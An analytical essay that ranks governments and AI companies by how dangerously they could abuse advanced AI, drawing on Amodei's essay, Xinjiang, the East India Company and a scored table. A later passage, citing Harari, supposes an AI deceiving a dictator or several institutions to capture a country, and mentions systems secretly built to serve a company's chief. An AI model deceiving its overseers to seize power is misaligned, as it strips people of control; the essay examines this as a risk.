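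The technology was crude by current standards, since much of it only matched records, and it needed an enormous number of people. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted more than 90,000 advertisements for security jobs in Xinjiang in about a year. Some of those recruits could have leaked documents or looked the other way, and evidently a few people did leak, but a more capable system would need fewer recruits.

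Beraja and colleagues' main results include only contracts signed by prefectures and lower levels of government, so they leave out the almost 40% of Xinjiang's security contracts for AI that the regional government signed.

The Chinese government's conduct in Xinjiang is strong evidence of what it would do to its own people with better AI, but much weaker evidence of what it would do to anyone else.

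### Governments that import the technology

A government can abuse AI that it didn't build. Uganda's police used facial recognition from Huawei against people who had taken part in anti-government protests, according to a press article summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021). The government was also considering linking the system to the tax and immigration authorities. Local organisations called for a ban, with little or no effect.

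The Gulf monarchies, where American companies are helping to build very large data centres, fit Amodei's third class better. Reuters reported in 2019 that the United Arab Emirates had hired former American intelligence staff to help hack the phones of dissidents and journalists. One of the targets, the human-rights activist Ahmed Mansoor, received a ten-year prison sentence in 2018 for social media posts.

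If such a government seized a data centre, it could run whatever models were there, but it couldn't easily get new chips or better models from the country whose property it had taken. Its advantage would shrink as AI improved elsewhere. Amodei also concedes that these data centres could help democracies compete with China if companies from democracies control them. He is cautious mainly about very large ones. These governments are therefore a serious danger to their own critics but probably not to the world, unless progress in AI slows enough for a stolen system to stay near the frontier.

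### A company that ruled Bengal

Companies have ruled countries before. The English East India Company began in 1600 as a group of London merchants with a royal charter to trade in Asia. In 1757 its officer Robert Clive, with about 3,000 men, defeated the ruler of Bengal, whose army was more than ten times as large. Clive had won over one of the enemy's commanders, Mir Jafar, who kept his troops out of the fighting. The Company made Mir Jafar the new ruler, replaced him three years later when he couldn't pay what it demanded, then put him back.

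In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the East India Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Drought and famine followed in 1769–70, and estimates of the death toll range from about one million to ten million. The Company gave little relief, kept collecting taxes, and raised its dividend to 12.5%. Its governor Warren Hastings later reported that tax receipts for 1771 exceeded those for 1768, before the famine, because officials had "violently kept up" the old level.

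Britain had an elected parliament (although very few people could vote), courts and a free press throughout. They did very little for Bengal at first, because the victims were far away and many members of Parliament owned the Company's shares. Parliament finally acted because the Company nearly went bankrupt in 1772 and asked for a loan. In return for the loan, Parliament passed a law in 1773 to supervise the Company, followed by a stronger one in 1784. But the Company kept its army, which had around 200,000 soldiers by 1803, and the British government took over its territories only in 1858, after a huge rebellion.

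The East India Company's directors wanted revenue. They didn't intend to starve anyone, but nobody in Bengal could make them consider the harm they were doing. Ordinary commercial motives were enough to produce an atrocity once a company had soldiers and its victims had no vote, no shares and no court that would hear them.

### What AI companies have, and what they lack

AI companies usually have access to the best models before anyone else, including governments. They also have large data centres and a huge audience. Amodei suggests that a company could use its products to brainwash its customers, which would be hard to detect if the model nudged each person differently. But no AI company has an army, a police force or the right to collect taxes. Much of what a company would have to do to build an autocracy would be illegal or, in his words, "exceedingly suspicious".

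The East India Company's history suggests two ways around this. One is to get a government's permission. The Company's charter let it raise troops, and the British government found it useful against the French. The other is to become indispensable to a ruler, as the Company did with Mir Jafar. An AI company that ran a weak state's tax collection, police and communications could gain similar influence without soldiers, because the ruler would fall if the company withdrew. A company could also sell an army systems secretly designed to serve the company's chief executive, as Forethought fears.

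One big difference is distance. Clive's letters took about six months to reach London, so he could win a war before his directors knew it had started. An American AI company is a few hours' flight from officials who could raid its offices and who have already shown they can make it switch off a model within hours. This is a good reason to rank companies below the governments that have power over them, at least until a company's AI can defend it.

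Amodei wants companies to make public commitments that outsiders could check. They could promise not to build or stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their products as propaganda. A company that planned to break these promises would still make them, but they would make it clear to an employee who noticed a secret drone factory that it was wrong.

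Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, finds it "curious" that the head of an AI company ranked AI companies below minor autocracies as potential abusers of the technology. His suspicion seems justified, because a leading company would have more advanced models than a Gulf state that had seized a data centre. However, the state would already have the means to coerce people, such as prisons.

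### Whether autocracies are dangerous abroad

A common objection to ranking China first is that a government can be autocratic at home without being aggressive abroad. Amodei himself says the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI. If so, it isn't obvious why Americans should feel threatened, or how an American lead would help anyone in Xinjiang.

History gives this objection some force. China hasn't fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Since then the United States has invaded Grenada, Panama, Afghanistan and Iraq, and in 2026 it bombed Iran. Mowshowitz strongly supports keeping advanced chips from China, but he nevertheless thinks the United States is presumably the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others.

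China seized Tibet in 1950–51, fought India in 1962, and has built military bases on disputed reefs in the South China Sea. It refuses to rule out taking Taiwan by force, and it regards Taiwan's 23 million people as its own citizens, so they would not be safe even if China repressed only its own people. China's recent restraint may reflect American strength more than Chinese preferences, and no government's past behaviour shows how it would act if nobody could resist.

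Amodei has another reply, which doesn't depend on Chinese aggression. Even if several powers had AI and none could conquer the rest, each could still rule its own population so tightly that nobody could ever overthrow it. He compares this to the rival empires in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He thinks the world should try to prevent such regimes for their victims' sake.

That is right morally, but it supports his policy less than he suggests. Withholding the best chips might keep the Chinese government from reading and analysing every conversation in the country, but it would do little against the facial recognition the police already have, which runs on much more ordinary equipment. And an American military lead wouldn't free anybody in China unless America used it to threaten or attack a nuclear power.

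### Whether naming a rival makes it more dangerous

A state that arms itself for defence can frighten its rival into arming too, which leaves both less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Critics think publicly ranking China as the worst danger has the same effect.

Events in September 2026 partly support them. Amodei wrote on 12 September that a Chinese lead in AI would put the world in grave danger and that America should keep restricting chip sales. China's foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering, and the state-run newspaper *Global Times* called his essay a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The next day, a senior Chinese security official published an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hold back other countries.

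The reaction in Washington may have mattered more. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that calls for one were part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake America, KPBS reports. Trump and Amodei drew opposite conclusions from the same fear.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that America can't just stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks how far ahead China would have to be, in which capabilities, and for how long. He also asks how China would react if America got the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

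One answer to the critics is that China is probably reacting more to the chip controls than to the words. A tactful American government that kept the controls would get much the same response. Calling a government dangerous also doesn't rule out negotiating with it. President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and signed a treaty with it in 1987 that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles.

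Amodei's view seems to have moved in this direction. In January he couldn't see how anyone could persuade autocracies to stop developing AI, and by September he said that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation. The second position is harder to reconcile with an American lead, because China is unlikely to agree to a slowdown that keeps it behind.

### Whether an AI could capture a dictator

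In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari gives a different reason to fear autocracies. He thinks an AI may be able to take over a dictatorship more easily than a democracy, because it would need to manipulate only one person. A president fooled by an AI would still face Congress, the courts, state governors and the press.

His example is the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to the island of Capri in AD 26. Sejanus, the commander of his guard, controlled much of the information that reached him and used it to destroy rivals. For several years Sejanus was nearly the real ruler of Rome. An AI that summarised a dictator's intelligence reports and advised him whom to trust would be in a similar position.

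If an AI had an even chance of deceiving any one institution, it would have a 50% chance of capturing a country with a single centre of power. Its chance of deceiving all five institutions in a group of five would be about 3%, but only if they were independent, which they wouldn't be if they all took advice from the same model.

Dictators also tend to be suspicious. Tiberius eventually had Sejanus executed after a warning, reportedly from a relative. China's leaders have strong reasons to distrust any system they can't control, and since 2023 their rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Still, a subordinate who is afraid to report bad news will also be afraid to report that the leader's favourite AI is lying.

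An AI taking power for itself would be an accident rather than abuse. Harari's argument applies to abuse when a person secretly controls the AI, such as an engineer or a minister who controls a dictator's AI adviser. It then applies just as well to a company that one founder controls, or to a democracy whose president no longer listens to anyone but the AI.

### The interests of those who do the ranking

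Amodei gains if people accept his ranking. Chip controls hold back Chinese companies that compete with Anthropic, often with cheaper models. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has also sold its models to American defence and intelligence agencies. The business news site Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as positioning, in which a billionaire begged society to restrain a technology he was racing to build.

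The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, and David Sacks, whom Trump made his AI adviser, have accused Anthropic of spreading fear to influence regulation. LeCun thinks the aim is to burden open models, which compete with Anthropic's. Amodei rejects the charge. LeCun and Sacks have interests too, since LeCun has founded his own AI company and Sacks made his career as a technology investor.

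The ranking looks different from China. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote in September 2026 that AI might lead either to communism or to a world like the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few technology companies keep the best AI for themselves. Zhang (2026) translates his post in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu, who works for a competitor, doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI openly and cheaply, and he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the best of it. He also broke off his description of communism, saying he was worried about the censors, which suggests that he can criticise American companies more safely than he can discuss politics at home.

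Nearly everybody who knows the subject has a stake in it, so it is sensible to give less weight to the parts of a ranking that suit its author and more to the parts that don't. Amodei ranks AI companies fourth, which deserves less weight because he runs one. He ranks democracies second, which deserves more because democratic governments are his customers and can punish his company, as the American government did a month later. Ranking China first suits his business, but he bases it partly on China's conduct in Xinjiang, for which the evidence comes from others.

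### How the order depends on the victims

The table applies the five criteria to Amodei's four classes, with America standing for the democracies because it has by far the most AI.

| Actor | Access | Means of coercion | Motive | Checks | Past conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's government | Models close behind America's, far fewer chips | Large army and police, mass surveillance | Keeping the party in power, gaining Taiwan | Very few at home, rival states abroad | Mass repression at home, no major war since 1979 |
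| American government | Can buy, restrict or perhaps requisition the leading models | The strongest armed forces, with legal limits on using them at home | Staying ahead of China, and a president's wish to keep power | Elections, courts and Congress, which do little for foreigners | Secret surveillance at home, invasions abroad |
| Non-democratic states with large data centres | Many chips, no leading models of their own | Police and mostly modest armies | Silencing critics | Few at home, but suppliers can withhold chips | Jailing and hacking dissidents |
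| AI companies | The best models, usually before anyone else | Mainly hacking and persuasion | Profit, beating rivals, founders' ideals | Governments, staff and competitors | Too short to show much |

Ranking the actors requires deciding how much weight to give each group of victims. The scores below, out of ten, are rough judgements of the danger each actor poses, taking into account its chance of getting the technology. For companies, "own people" means people in the company's home country.

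| Actor | Danger to its own people | Danger to foreigners | Both weighted equally | 80% of the weight on foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's government | 9 | 5 | 7 | 5.8 |
| American government | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| Non-democratic states with large data centres | 6 | 1 | 3.5 | 2 |
| AI companies | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Giving an actor's own people and foreigners equal weight reproduces Amodei's order. If only an actor's own people count, the states with large data centres rank above America. Companies overtake those states when foreigners receive 60% of the weight, and America comes first when they receive more than about 71%.

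A weight above 71% on the treatment of foreigners is reasonable. If every person counts equally and a holder can reach the whole world, nearly all of America's potential victims are foreigners, as are about 83% of China's. As a holder's power grows, its treatment of its own citizens becomes a worse guide to the total harm it might do. With a smaller lead, a government can reach its own people much more easily than foreigners, so its domestic conduct matters more.

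The result also depends heavily on China's score of 5 for danger to foreigners. Someone who expects China to become aggressive once nobody could resist it might raise that score to 8, which would put China first whatever the weights. America's 7 is high partly because America is more likely to have the lead. If both governments had the same lead, China could easily be the more dangerous abroad as well, because no Chinese voter, judge or newspaper could object to what it did there.

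The insiders Forethought describes could suddenly change the scores. An American president or project leader who used AI to escape the control of Congress and the courts might be as dangerous to Americans as China's government is to the Chinese, while keeping America's reach abroad. With scores of 9 at home and 7 abroad, that person would rank above China's government under any weighting that counted foreigners at all.
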